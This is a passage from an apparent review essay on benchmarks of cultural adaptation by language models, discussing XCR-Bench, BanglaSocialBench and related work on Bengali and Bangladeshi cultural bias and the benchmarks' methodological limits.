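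The published instructions ask for an adaptation to Bengali culture without mentioning either place, so the team seems to have compared the same answer with both references. If a model replaces Halloween with Durga Puja, its answer matches one reference but not the other, and no single festival could match both. The result shows what models do by default, which matters to a Bangladeshi user who asks for a "Bengali" version, but not how well they would adapt a sentence for Bangladesh if asked.

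*BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) did specify Bangladesh. Native speakers wrote 1,719 questions in Bengali about forms of address, family relationships and social customs, and 12 models answered them. When models used a kinship term from the wrong religious community, 11 of the 12 erred significantly more often in one direction. Most often, a model used a term associated with Muslims for a family that the question identified as Hindu, either directly or through a name such as Arnab Roy.

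Both studies tested GPT-4o, which leaned towards West Bengal when asked about Bengali culture and towards Muslim terms when asked about Bangladesh. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and Sijan and colleagues had only 24 to 65 such errors per model. But it suggests that models don't have a fixed preference for one community. They may use whatever they associate most strongly with the place or group in the instructions, and overlook details about the people involved.

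The direction also varies in other kinds of systems. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) examined models trained to judge whether Bengali text is favourable or unfavourable. Half rated Bangladeshi identity more positively, and 26 percent rated Indian identity more positively.

### What the pairs add

Kabir and colleagues compare XCR-Bench with six earlier datasets and list it as the only one with annotated items, Hall's levels and a full set of cross-cultural pairs. The comparison overstates the difference. It lists CAMT as having no item annotation, although CAMT labels its items and their categories. It leaves out the *Friends* dialogues, which the paper discusses elsewhere. It also lists no pairs for Peskov and colleagues, even though their volunteers named German counterparts for famous Americans.

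Even so, none of those datasets is built from items marked in sentences and paired with human-written counterparts. CAMT mostly has translations of items, not counterparts. The *Friends* dialogues have marked items but no approved replacements, and the dataset from Peskov and colleagues has replacements but no sentences. A test that has a human-written counterpart in a sentence can check what a model chose as well as whether it changed something. For example, the *Friends* editing score counted replacing a Thanksgiving turkey with a rickshaw as a success, but that replacement should score poorly against a reference that names a festive dish.

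XCR-Bench still shares weaknesses with the earlier tests. It has only one reference per adaptation, doesn't specify what the text is for, and relies on an automatic measure that agreed only weakly with people's ratings of recipes. The paper reports no human ratings of the models' adaptations. All the source items are Western, so the benchmark can't test whether a model would notice that an American reader needs help with *pahela baishakh*.

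The adaptation task marks the item for the model, which removes a difficulty that the *Friends* test included. A model normally has to find the item before adapting it, and even the best model in XCR-Bench found only 59 percent of items exactly. XCR-Bench could also ask models to adapt unmarked sentences and compare the results with those for marked ones. The difference would show how much failing to notice items lowers their performance, which neither test currently measures.

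Models were instructed to answer "non-transferable" when the target culture had no equivalent, but the annotators used that label only for conflicts with local norms. A model that followed its instructions could therefore give an answer that differed from the reference.

Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark covers few cultures because their resources were limited. They tried only one style of instruction because commercial models are expensive to run. They also say that the benchmark omits parts of Newmark's scheme, including ecology and gestures, because they concentrated on norms and values.

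*CultureForest* (2026) cites XCR-Bench as a test of how models apply cultural knowledge in adaptation. *CultureForest* bases each of its own questions on a few explicit cultural norms and tests whether the model can reason from them. This helps distinguish missing knowledge of a custom from a failure to apply that knowledge, which an adaptation score alone can't do.

The published XCR-Bench results cover only models from 2024 and early 2025, except for DeepSeek-V3.2 on the identification task. There appear to be no published results for the models released in 2026.
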